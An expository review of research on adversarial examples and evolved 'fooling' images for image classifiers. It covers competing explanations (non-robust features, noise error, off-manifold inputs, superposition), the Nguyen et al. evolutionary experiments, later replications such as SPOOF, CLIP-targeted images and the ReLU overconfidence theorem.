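In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no such information. He searched for changes that would fool one ResNet-18 while ten others still gave the correct label. These changes fooled their target 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained network gave the intended wrong label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for changes made by ordinary projected gradient descent. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his changes, accuracy on real photographs was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for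 ordinary perturbations of the same maximum size.

Nakkiran also built a dataset of noisy all-black and all-white images in which a tenth of the labels were wrong. A simple linear rule withstands a change of up to 0.9 in every pixel, but a ResNet-18 that had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). They agreed that adversarial examples can come from such defects, but claimed that repairing the defects would not be enough, because useful but fragile features would remain.

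The usefulness of non-robust features depends on the training task. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built CIFAR-10 datasets containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. They trained networks on them in four ways: ordinary training with labels, matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. In the worst of the four, networks trained on robust features kept 79.1% of the accuracy they would have had with full images, while those trained on non-robust features kept 30.7%. Adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same.

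Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training. Their conclusion limits the features account but does not refute it, because Ilyas and colleagues defined a useful feature as one that predicts labels, and non-robust features still predict them.

### The link to errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, asked how close the nearest error should be, given how often a classifier fails on noisy copies of an image. If the boundary between right and wrong labels is flat, the answer is exact. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of Gaussian noise added to each value and *μ* the resulting error rate. The distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then

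$$d = -\sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ⁻¹(*μ*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction *μ* of the area to its left. For an error rate of 1% it is −2.33, so noise with *σ* = 0.1 implies an error at an L2 distance of about 0.23.

The number of pixels does not appear in this formula, but it determines how far the noise moves the image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54, from the original. If the network occasionally misclassifies such copies, another error therefore lies more than twenty times closer to the original. The adversarial perturbation can be this much smaller because it goes straight towards the boundary, while nearly all of the noise runs parallel to it.

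The formula also helps explain the noise results on MNIST. For Szegedy and colleagues' network with 100-unit layers, the average distortion of 0.058 corresponds to an L2 distance of about 1.6. A flat boundary at that distance is sixteen standard deviations away for noise of standard deviation 0.1, so the noise would almost never cross it, and they saw no errors.

Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For most test images, the nearest error they could find was about as far away as the formula predicted. The largest discrepancy was in an adversarially trained network, where errors were farther away than predicted.

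One theorem holds for boundaries of any shape. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of a photograph at *σ* = 0.1. Then at least half of those copies lie within 0.23 of an error. A flat boundary gives this distance, and no other shape can give a larger one. The theorem applies to the noisy copies and does not guarantee an error equally near the clean photograph.

This account explains much about the distances, but as Ilyas and colleagues point out, it doesn't explain why networks fail on noisy images. If it is right, a method that moves the boundary away from images should help against both noise and adversarial changes. Ford and colleagues found that training on noisy images and adversarial training each helped against both.

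### Images outside the range of the data

A network learns only from images that cameras or other sources produce. Researchers often picture such images as lying on a thin curved surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible images. Training does little to constrain the network's output just off this surface, and an adversarial perturbation could move an image there without visibly changing it. This idea is hard to test for photographs because nobody knows exactly where the surface is.

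Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided the problem by using artificial images of curves. The task was to decide whether a curve crosses itself. A formula generated each curve from 1,200 numbers, so changing the numbers always gave another valid image, and a program could recompute the correct answer. They trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million images without repeating any, and it classified 98.75% of test images correctly.

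Changing the pixels directly, with an L2 size of only 0.15, cut accuracy to 12.86%, while the most successful attack that changed the underlying numbers left it at 94.8%. Keeping the images on the manifold thus removed more than 90% of the adversarial errors. Most of the remaining errors were on hard cases, such as curves that almost touched. The sizes of the two attacks are in different units, so this compares the pixel attack with the best on-manifold attack found, not with one of equal strength.

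In a second test, they kept the pixel attack and widened the manifold by adding noise to the training images. Accuracy under attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. Ford and colleagues' account also predicts an improvement, so this result doesn't favour either explanation. The benefit shrank in larger images. At 120 pixels on a side, an attack with the same change per pixel reduced accuracy to 88.52%.

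Kindermans and Staats did not expect such complete protection on photographs, which have more ambiguous labels and far fewer examples. They predicted that a larger and cleaner version of ImageNet would still leave networks vulnerable to adversarial examples.

### Features that share directions

A newer explanation is based on how the network represents features internally. Many researchers think that a layer represents each feature, such as stripes or fur, as a direction in the space of its outputs. A layer with 512 outputs can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. ResNet-18 must distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 classes from 512 numbers, so some of its class directions have to overlap. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

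If the layer's output is a sum of feature directions *v*ᵢ, each of length 1 and multiplied by an activation *a*ᵢ, then reading off feature *j* gives

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \, (v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The second term is interference from the other features. It stays small on ordinary images because few features are active at once, but an adversary can activate many of them slightly. If "stripes" has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 100 other features, raising each of those features by 0.05 raises the reading for stripes by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, even though the image has no new stripes. Small changes add up as they do in the linear account, but across features instead of pixels.

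Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then recover them. When fewer features were active at a time, the networks packed more features together and generally became easier to disrupt. Adversarial training reduced the packing. In full-size ResNet-18 networks, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and only indirectly. For each network, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that tries to break a layer's output into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the outputs of more robust networks more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition.

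In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025, revised 2026), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues built a toy classifier for which they could calculate the correct label after any change to the input. The classifier had adversarial examples when it had fewer hidden dimensions than classes, but when the numbers were equal, it learned directions at right angles and 1,000 attempts failed to produce one. Projected gradient descent found almost exactly the perturbations that their theory predicted, though a competent optimiser should find them because the network was linear.

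In an experiment with unrelated input features, networks trained from different random starts arranged the features differently, and 5% of adversarial examples transferred between them. When pairs of features were correlated, 33% transferred. With a stronger pattern of correlations, every network arranged the features in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. In this setting at least, structure in the data gives separately trained networks the same weaknesses.

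Evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues forced a vision transformer to pass all its information about ten CIFAR-10 classes through a bottleneck of two numbers. The overlaps between class directions predicted how a perturbation would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89, but the network classified only 58.7% of unaltered test images correctly. With ten numbers, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16, but adversarial examples still existed. In a network without the bottleneck, strong weight decay reduced the number of dimensions used and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but isn't necessary.

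### Where the accounts conflict

Most of these explanations can be true together. Linearity explains how small changes add up, and the noise formula describes how far away the resulting errors should be. Fragile features and superposition may explain why a network is sensitive to particular directions. Superposition may also be how a network stores fragile features, but Gorton and Lewis offer this as a theoretical explanation of the relabelling result and did not test it.

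Researchers disagree about whether a perturbation contains information about the world or only about one network. The relabelling experiment shows that ordinary perturbations of photographs contain information that helps with new photographs. We wouldn't expect this if perturbations worked purely because of overfitting or accidental behaviour off the manifold. But predictive patterns too faint to see can't be the only cause either. A network trained on 66 million curve images, which should contain no such patterns, was still easy to fool, even though it saw each image only once, with the correct label, and so had little chance to memorise accidental details.

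Strict versions of the linear account have less support. If linearity were the main cause, less linear networks should be harder to fool, but Ilyas and colleagues cite work in which they were not. They also cite adversarial examples in places where the linear approximation fails. Li and colleagues found poor transfer between training methods, which does not fit well with the idea that all networks resemble one linear classifier of the dataset.

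The features account has the most direct support as an explanation for perturbations of photographs that transfer between networks trained with labels. Perturbations that fool only one network need another explanation, and the evidence favours several causes over one. How much superposition contributes in practice is still unclear. To find out, researchers would need to reduce superposition in a full-size classifier without changing anything else, then measure whether the classifier became harder to fool. Gorton and Lewis wanted to run this experiment but had no method for controlling superposition in such a network.

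## Evolving images that a network labels with near certainty

An adversarial example is meant to stay as close as possible to a photograph, but Nguyen and colleagues dropped that requirement. They started from random images, allowed any change, and looked for the image that received the highest confidence in each class. They mainly used an evolutionary algorithm, which randomly changes copies of its best candidates and keeps the copies that score higher. This is a black-box method because it needs the network's confidence scores but not its weights or gradients.

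### One search for all the classes

An ordinary evolutionary algorithm would need a separate run for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Nguyen and colleagues used MAP-Elites instead, an algorithm that keeps the best individual found so far for each of many goals. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, illustrate it with robot design, where the algorithm looks for the fastest robot at every combination of height and weight. For fooling images, each class is a goal, and the archive holds one image per class, its current champion. After filling the archive from a set of random images, the program repeats four steps:

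1. Choose one champion at random and copy it.
2. Mutate the copy, which means changing it at random.
3. Run the network on the copy and record its confidence in every class.
4. Compare the copy with each class's champion, and replace every champion that it beats.

Suppose an archive for three classes holds champions with confidences of 0.40 for "cat", 0.30 for "dog" and 0.45 for "car". The program copies and mutates the car champion, and the network gives the copy 0.15 for "cat", 0.35 for "dog" and 0.50 for "car". The copy replaces the dog and car champions, while the cat champion stays. The copy competes for every place in the archive, whereas a new candidate in standard MAP-Elites competes for only one.

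The dog champion in this example descends from an image that the search had been improving as a car. Mouret and Clune call this "goal switching" and cite an experiment in which one shared search found better solutions than a separate search for each goal. The fooling results do not depend on goal switching. Nguyen and colleagues report getting the same results when they evolved images for one class at a time, though MAP-Elites needed less computation.

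Runs are measured in generations, each a batch of new images. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) rebuilt the experiments with 400 images per generation. At that rate, 5,000 generations amount to two million images, or an average of 2,000 per ImageNet class.

### Two ways to describe an image

A mutation's effect depends on the encoding, which is how a list of genes describes an image. Nguyen and colleagues compared two encodings.

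In the direct encoding, every pixel value is a separate gene. An MNIST image has 784 genes, one grey level per pixel. An ImageNet image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608, because each pixel needs a hue, a saturation and a brightness. The values start as random noise between 0 and 255. Each gene initially has a 10% chance of changing in every mutation, and this rate halves every 1,000 generations so that the search makes broad changes early and fine adjustments later. Because the genes change independently, the images look like television static throughout.

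The second encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, a small network that takes a pixel's *x* and *y* coordinates and returns its colour. The program runs it once for every pixel to draw the image. In *Exploiting Regularity Without Development*, Stanley (2006) proposed CPPNs as a shortcut to the kinds of pattern found in living bodies, such as an insect's matching left and right sides and its repeated segments.

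Simple functions of position are enough to produce such patterns. A bell-shaped (Gaussian) function of *x* has the same value at equal distances to the left and right of the centre, so an image that uses it for brightness is symmetrical. The sine of *y* rises and falls at regular intervals, which gives stripes that repeat down the image. Feeding one function into another combines their effects, as in this row of five pixels:

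| Position *x* | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, exp(−*x*²) | 0.02 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Sine of 6 times the Gaussian | 0.11 | 0.80 | −0.28 | 0.80 | 0.11 |

The bottom row has bands of light and dark that mirror each other. If a mutation changes the 6 to a 12, more bands appear on both sides. A single gene can therefore change the whole image while keeping it regular, whereas a gene in the direct encoding changes only one value of one pixel.

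In the fooling experiments, each unit of a CPPN computes a sine, a Gaussian, an S-shaped curve or a straight line. The search tries simple patterns first because the CPPNs start with no units between input and output, and mutations gradually add units and connections or change the weights and functions.

### Results on handwritten digits

LeNet mislabels fewer than 1% of real test digits, but it was easy to fool. For each of the ten digits, every run with the direct encoding took fewer than 50 generations to find static that LeNet labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. The median confidence was 99.99% by generation 200. None of the images resembles a handwritten digit.

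Nguyen and colleagues thought that the CPPN encoding might give more recognisable results because it can draw strokes. It also reached 99.99% confidence, after only a few generations, but its images contained strokes and still no readable digits. However, images labelled "1" tended to have vertical bars, and those labelled "2" a horizontal bar in the lower half. The images for "3" and "8" often resembled each other, perhaps because a 3 joined to its mirror image makes an 8. The same tendencies appeared across 50 separate runs, so they probably reflect what LeNet had learned about these digits rather than chance in a single run.

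### Results on ImageNet

One possible explanation was that LeNet had overfitted to MNIST, which has only 60,000 training images. Nguyen and colleagues tested this idea with AlexNet, trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. They made the task slightly harder by averaging AlexNet's confidence over ten overlapping crops of each image, half of them mirrored, so a pattern had to work in more than one position.

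The direct encoding did much worse on AlexNet's 1,000 classes than on MNIST, with a median confidence across classes of 21.59% after 20,000 generations. It still produced static that AlexNet labelled with at least 99% confidence for 45 classes. The CPPN encoding reached a median of 88.11% in only 5,000 generations, with many images above 99.99%.

For comparison, AlexNet's median confidence on photographs that it labels correctly is 86.7%. A cut-off at that level would reject half of those photographs and still accept the evolved images for more than half of the classes. High confidence alone therefore can't show that an image is a photograph of anything. These results don't mean that a typical meaningless image scores as highly as a photograph, because each evolved image is the best of thousands of attempts.

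The large gap between the two encodings suggested that ImageNet networks were fairly resistant to static, but later results make this doubtful. One problem may have been the mutation rate, which halves every 1,000 generations. With 196,608 genes, the expected number of changes per copy falls below one after generation 15,000, so most copies in the last quarter of the run would be identical to their parents.

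Gupta and colleagues repeated both searches on AlexNet and on two newer networks, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, first with the original settings and then with a much larger budget of 50,000 images per class. They also tried a simpler method of their own, SPOOF (Simple Pixel Operations for Out-of-Distribution Fooling). It starts with a black image, sets one colour value of one pixel to a random level, and keeps the change only if the confidence in the target class rises. It uses no archive or population of images. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 classes.

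| Search and images tried per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| CPPN, 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| Direct, 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Direct, 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| SPOOF, 50,000 | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

The AlexNet figures under the original settings are close to those from 2014. With the larger budget, the direct encoding overtook the CPPN encoding, so most of the original gap came from the length of the search. AlexNet labels some images of static with high confidence, but they take longer to find.

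Newer designs were not consistently harder to fool. ResNet-50 was the hardest to fool with either evolutionary search, but SPOOF still reached a median of 98.02% on it. The vision transformer was by far the easiest to fool with static, reaching 95.08% within the original budget.

The SPOOF images are almost empty, with an average of between 1.25% and 3.62% of the black canvas changed, depending on the network. Covering all 1,000 classes on AlexNet took 0.2 hours, compared with 73.8 hours for the long CPPN search. SPOOF's mean confidence on AlexNet was only 75.42%, lower than its median, which implies that it failed on a minority of classes.

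### Following the gradient instead

Anyone with access to the network's weights can replace random mutation with the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, had already done this for a different purpose, to see what a network had learned about each class. They looked for the image *I* that solves

$$\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \|I\|_2^2$$

where *S*_c is the raw score of class *c* and *λ* sets the strength of a penalty on large pixel values. They measured pixel values relative to the average training image, so the penalty keeps the result from straying too far from a flat, average picture. The results contain recognisable fragments such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles.

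Simonyan and colleagues chose to maximise the raw score because the softmax confidence for a class can rise without any increase in that class's score. In the earlier example with scores of 3 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "car", lowering the last two scores by 2 each raises the confidence for "cat" from 84.4% to 97.6%. When they maximised the confidence instead, the class was less visible in the images.

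Nguyen and colleagues maximised the softmax output to get high confidence. They started with the average ImageNet image plus faint noise, with a standard deviation of one 8-bit step, and followed the gradient until AlexNet's confidence reached 99.99%. This worked for the 20 classes they show, and the images are mostly unrecognisable. They look quite different from both kinds of evolved image, and different starting noise leads to different results.

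They then added restrictions that favour more natural images. Shrinking the pixel values by 1% at every step made the images somewhat more recognisable and lowered the average confidence to 98.6%. Blurring the images slightly and setting the faintest pixels to zero at each step changed their appearance further. Under the strongest restrictions, many classes never reached 99%, but some images became clearer. Maximising confidence alone did not produce recognisable content, so that content came largely from the restrictions.

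The same researchers later found restrictions that produced clearly recognisable images for most classes. In a 2015 NVIDIA interview, *Harnessing the Caffe Framework for Deep Visualization*, they explain that this did not solve the fooling problem because a unit that responds strongly to a recognisable school bus can respond just as strongly to an unrecognisable pattern.

### Parts of an object without the whole

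Many of the CPPN images contain colors or patterns typical of their class. The image for "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and "remote control" has a grid of buttons. But they lack the overall structure of the object. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the search rewards only features that distinguish one class from the others. An image does not need to show a round ball to be labeled "baseball" if red stitching on white is enough to rule out the other 999 classes.

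The images were surprisingly varied. Szegedy and colleagues had shown that an invisible change can switch an image's label, so the archive could have filled with a thousand nearly identical pictures. One likely reason it didn't is that a CPPN is badly suited to drawing the fine, pixel-by-pixel pattern of an adversarial perturbation, so the search had to use larger shapes and colours.

Closely related classes were an exception. Within one run, the images for three kinds of lizard ended up similar, and so did those for three kinds of toy dog. The images' shared ancestry explains part of this, since the best image for one lizard is a good starting point for another. But an image can only become the best for a second class if the network gives it a high score there too, so the network must be using some of the same features for both. Other runs produced different patterns for the same lizards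 and dogs, so evidently many different patterns can get a confident "lizard" label from AlexNet.

Many of the images repeat one element many times. CPPNs produce repetition easily, so Nguyen and colleagues tested whether it was just a side effect of the encoding. They removed some of the copies by hand and ran the network on what remained. In many images the confidence fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it.

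They infer that the network relies more on small and medium-sized features than on the global structure of an object. A network that had learned how many ears a fox has, and where they belong, should become less confident when shown a dozen pairs. The test gives fairly weak support for this reading, because they edited selected images and do not report how often confidence fell overall. Repetition is also natural for some classes, as in a photograph of a bunch of bananas.

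Lehman, Risi and Clune (2016), in *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, saw a similar effect with solid shapes. Their CPPN takes the three coordinates of a point and outputs how much material to put there. A graphics program draws the resulting object from six angles, and a network similar to GoogLeNet scores each view. Several of the highest-scoring results, including those for bananas, ice lollies and matchsticks, contained multiple copies of the object, which the researchers report helped to raise the network's confidence.

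### Why cats and dogs were harder

In the CPPN results for ImageNet, the network gave noticeably low confidence scores to images evolved for 130 neighbouring classes. These classes are the dogs and cats, which ImageNet divides far more finely than most other things. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true.

One possible explanation is that AlexNet learned dogs and cats better because it was trained on so many of them. Each breed has about as many photographs as any other class, but the breeds together make up a very large set of similar images, and the network may devote more of its units to them. It would then overfit less on these animals and be harder to fool. If so, larger training sets should make networks harder to fool in general.

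The other explanation is based on the softmax. To get high confidence for a Japanese spaniel, an image must score well for that breed and badly for every similar one. Suppose it scores 2 points higher for "Japanese spaniel" than for one similar breed. Ignoring all other classes, the confidence is 88%. With ten similar breeds, each 2 points behind, it drops to 42%. If this explanation is right, adding more classes to the dataset should make fooling harder, even if the network has learned nothing more about each one.

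The experiments with solid shapes give some support to the softmax explanation. Lehman and colleagues' search also often stalled on single breeds of dog. They added broader goals to the archive, such as "dog", and scored an image on each by adding up the network's confidence in all the classes below it. An image that looked like several breeds could now survive as a champion and serve as a starting point for one of them. This raised the average confidence significantly, as one would expect if telling the breeds apart was the main obstacle. However, the average covered all 1,000 classes, so it doesn't show how much confidence rose for the dog breeds, and the result doesn't rule out an effect of training data.

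### How the images came to look as they do

Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to evolve recognisable pictures, not ones that fool a network, and they had good reason to expect success. On the website Picbreeder, visitors evolve CPPN images by picking the ones they like as parents of the next generation, and some of the results clearly depict objects. AlexNet's top label for these pictures often fits the visitor's chosen name. CPPNs can therefore produce pictures that both people and networks recognise, but selecting images by the network's confidence mostly produced images that people could not recognise.

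A few of the evolved images resemble their class once the viewer knows what it is. Examples include a chain-link fence, a computer keyboard, a digital clock, a strawberry and a monarch butterfly. Nguyen and colleagues argue that people would not come up with these labels unprompted, but they report no experiment with viewers.

They also entered a selection of the CPPN images in a juried student exhibition at the University of Wyoming. The jury accepted 35.5% of submissions and gave awards to 21.3%. The evolved images won an award, and the university's art museum displayed them.

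The same research group has described such images in different ways. The 2014 paper calls them unrecognisable, while Lehman and colleagues, one of whom also worked on that paper, say that many images from a companion study with the same method resembled "creative depictions of real-world objects". The difference may depend on which images each paper selected and whether viewers knew the labels.

### Transfer and a committee of networks

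If the evolved images contain real features of their classes, they should also fool networks that weren't used in the search. Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same design and data but different random starting weights. They evolved CPPN images for each network and showed them to the other.

| Evolved images | Both networks give the same label | Both give the same label with at least 99% confidence |
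|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 per network | 64.4% | 6.1% |
| MNIST, 300 per network | 46.0% | 27.3% |

The percentages are averages over the two directions. (The threshold for the last column comes from the *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*; the main text gives 99.99%.) With 1,000 classes, random agreement would be about 0.1%, so much of what the search found in one ImageNet network clearly works on the other too. But it seldom makes the other network nearly certain. When two ImageNet networks agreed on a label, the one used in the search was more confident in 96.6% of cases. Each image seems to combine features that both networks respond to with details that work on only one of them.

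Transfer was weaker between different designs. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet matched AlexNet's label on 17.3% of the images evolved for AlexNet. But Robinson and Graham found no transfer between these two designs for photographs with barely visible changes. A fooling image has no limit on size or contrast, which gives it more room for features that several networks share.

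Nguyen and colleagues next tested whether the search would still work against several networks combined. They averaged the confidence of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet (a slightly modified AlexNet) and evolved images against that average. After 4,000 generations, the search had found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes. A 90% average over three networks requires at least 70% from each, so these images fooled all three at once.

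The committee was harder to fool than AlexNet alone. The median confidence was 65.2% for the committee and 88.11% for AlexNet, though the AlexNet run was somewhat longer. Two of the committee's three networks had nearly the same design, so a more varied committee might have been even harder to fool. But results from longer searches suggest that more searching would probably have raised the committee's median above 65.2%.

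### Images that match many descriptions at once

Because softmax confidences sum to 1, no image can score close to 100% for two classes. Many newer systems do not have this restriction. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, converts an image and a caption into two lists of numbers and compares their directions. Their cosine similarity is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, though even a good match between a picture and its caption scores only about 0.3. Each caption gets its own score, and a high score for one does not lower the others.

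Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, made a single image that matches many captions. Their targets were the titles of ten famous works of art, including the *Mona Lisa* and *Guernica*. The real works score between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles. An image found using the gradient scored 0.54 or 0.55 with each of the ten titles.

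They also evolved such an image without access to the gradient. Mutating every pixel separately would have been too slow, so they evolved 7,056 numbers and used an image generator's decoder to turn them into a picture. Like a CPPN, the decoder lets one gene affect many pixels. The resulting image scored between 0.32 and 0.38 with the ten titles, about as high as the real works or higher. Images made for a small set of captions also scored well with related captions that were not used in the search.

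In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) returned to one target per image and applied the SPOOF search to similarity scores. They started with a white canvas and tried 50,000 changes for each ImageNet class. The finished images differed from the blank canvas in only 0.29% of their colour values, but their average CLIP similarity to the caption for their class was 0.331, compared with 0.267 for real photographs. That caption ranked first out of 1,000 for 94.1% of the images. Changing the same number of values at random had almost no effect.

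The method also worked on DINOv3, a model trained on images without captions, so the problem is not confined to models that compare pictures with text. The target for each class was the average of the model's outputs for 50 photographs, and 85.8% of the nearly blank images matched their own class best. Their mean similarity to the target was slightly lower than that of real photographs (0.537 against 0.580), but their median similarity was higher.

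Unlike many of the CPPN images from 2014, these images work only on the model used in the search. This makes sense if transfer depends on shared features, such as the colours of a starfish, because a few hundred scattered specks contain no such features.

The researchers also blended each nearly blank image step by step into a real photograph of the same class. The similarity score often dropped sharply as soon as the photograph began to show through, and recovered only near the end. If the specks were a faint version of what the photograph shows, the score should have stayed high or risen steadily. The researchers conclude that such images occupy isolated pockets far from natural photographs. A dip along one straight path can't prove isolation, since a curved path might avoid it, but it does show that a model can give high scores to two very different kinds of image and much lower scores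 to mixtures of the two.

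## Why confidence can be high far from natural images

Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation for fooling images is that their networks learn only to tell classes apart. Such a network, called a discriminative model, estimates *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of label *y* given image *x*. Its training does not require it to estimate how likely the image itself is. Training places boundaries between the classes, and each class gets everything on its side of them. In a space with thousands of dimensions, that region can be far larger than the part containing training examples. An image that looks nothing like a lion can therefore lie deep inside the "lion" region and get high confidence.

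A generative model instead learns *p*(*x*, *y*), which describes how often each image occurs with each label. It can classify images with Bayes' rule:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}$$

A generative model also provides *p*(*x*), which measures how probable the image is regardless of its label. Suppose that cats and dogs are equally common, and that the model gives a patch of static a density of 10^−900 as a cat and 10^−903 as a dog. Bayes' rule then gives 99.9% confidence in "cat", because the first density is a thousand times the second. But if real photographs have densities around 10^−200, the tiny *p*(*x*) shows that the static is neither animal. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a generative model might be harder to fool because it could lower its confidence when *p*(*x*) was low. They could not test this in 2014 because generative models did not yet work well on images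 as large as ImageNet's.

### How far plain noise gets

Goodfellow and colleagues agreed that high-confidence regions are large, but thought they were much easier to find. They called the evolutionary search "overkill", or perhaps necessary only on ImageNet. To show this, they fed classifiers Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every value, using 10,000 images for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. They counted an error whenever a classifier gave any class a probability above 50%.

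| Classifier | Error rate on noise | Average confidence in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network, MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with a separate output for each class, MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Linear softmax classifier, MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network, MNIST | 0% | none |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

The explanation for fooling images is the same as for small perturbations. A score that is close to a weighted sum of the inputs becomes more extreme as the input moves away from the data.

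Noise reached some classes much more often than others. On MNIST, 45.3% of the maxout network's errors were "5" and none were "8". On CIFAR-10, 49.7% were "frog", and five of the ten classes never came up. To get a chosen class *i*, Goodfellow and colleagues added one gradient step to the noise *x*:

$$x + \epsilon \nabla_x\, p(y = i \mid x)$$

On CIFAR-10, this worked every time for frogs and trucks, 24.7% of the time for airplanes, and 75.3% of the time on average. Each retry can use fresh noise, so producing an image that the network classifies as an airplane takes about four attempts on average.

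"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" also concludes that the regular patterns in the CPPN images come from the encoding and are not necessary for fooling a network. This is clearly right about symmetry and repetition, since images evolved without the CPPN encoding looked like static and fooled LeNet just as well. But the encoding does not explain why the "starfish" image is orange and blue.

The task in these experiments was easier than in the evolutionary search, which aimed for near certainty in every class. Goodfellow and colleagues did not test ImageNet, and they expected a single step to work less often with more classes because it might raise the network's confidence in the wrong class. The MNIST noise also isn't a valid image, because MNIST pixels lie between 0 and 1. Only about 34% of values drawn from this bell curve fall in that range, and half are negative, or darker than black.

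Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used noise within the valid range. They shuffled the pixels of training images or drew values uniformly at random, then blurred the result and stretched it to fill the range from 0 to 1. They also used a gradient search to raise the confidence, changing each value by at most 0.3. The table shows the average confidence in the top class. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

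| Training set | Real test images | Noise | Noise after gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100.0% |

MNIST networks were much less confident on noise within the valid pixel range than on Goodfellow and colleagues' noise. The pixel range is probably not the only reason, because the networks differed and Hein and colleagues trained theirs with weight decay, which reduces overconfidence. A 200-step gradient search still raised average confidence to almost exactly 100% on all four datasets. On small images, anyone with access to the network's gradients therefore doesn't need an evolutionary search to get high confidence, though plain noise is not always enough.

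### Confidence along a ray

Hein and colleagues also proved that, for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), confidence approaches 100% along almost any straight line away from the origin, where every input value is zero. The points where a ReLU switches between outputting zero and passing its input through divide the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region the network is linear, so every class score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

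Now multiply an image *x* by a growing factor *α*. The result moves along a ray from the origin and passes through one region after another. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot return to a region once it has left. Because there are only finitely many, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the score of class *k* is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where *v*ₖ and *a*ₖ are the weights and the constant for that region. The class whose score rises fastest pulls further and further ahead of the rest, and the softmax turns the growing lead into near certainty.

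For a two-class example, suppose the ray is already in its final region at *α* = 1, with a score of 0.5*α* + 1 for "cat" and 0.2*α* + 2 for "dog":

| Factor *α* | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat score | 1.5 | 3.5 | 6 | 11 | 21 |
| Dog score | 2.2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Confidence in "cat" | 33.2% | 62.2% | 88.1% | 99.3% | 99.998% |

The network labels the original image "dog", but the "cat" score grows faster and overtakes the "dog" score at *α* = 3.3. The theorem is limited to "almost any" ray because two classes could tie exactly for the fastest growth. It also requires that no two classes have identical weights within a region, and identical weights would be very unusual in a normally trained network.

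Adjusting the softmax does not remove the effect. A common correction for overconfidence divides all the scores by a constant called the temperature. With a temperature of 10, confidence in "cat" still reaches 99.3%, but at *α* = 170 instead of 20. Rejecting images with low confidence doesn't help either, since these images have high confidence. OpenMax, Bendale and Boult's layer for rejecting unfamiliar images, instead checks whether the activation vector itself is unusual. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence to noise, but these also reached 99.9% when the input was scaled up enough. The median scaling factor for their MNIST network was 3 × 10^15.

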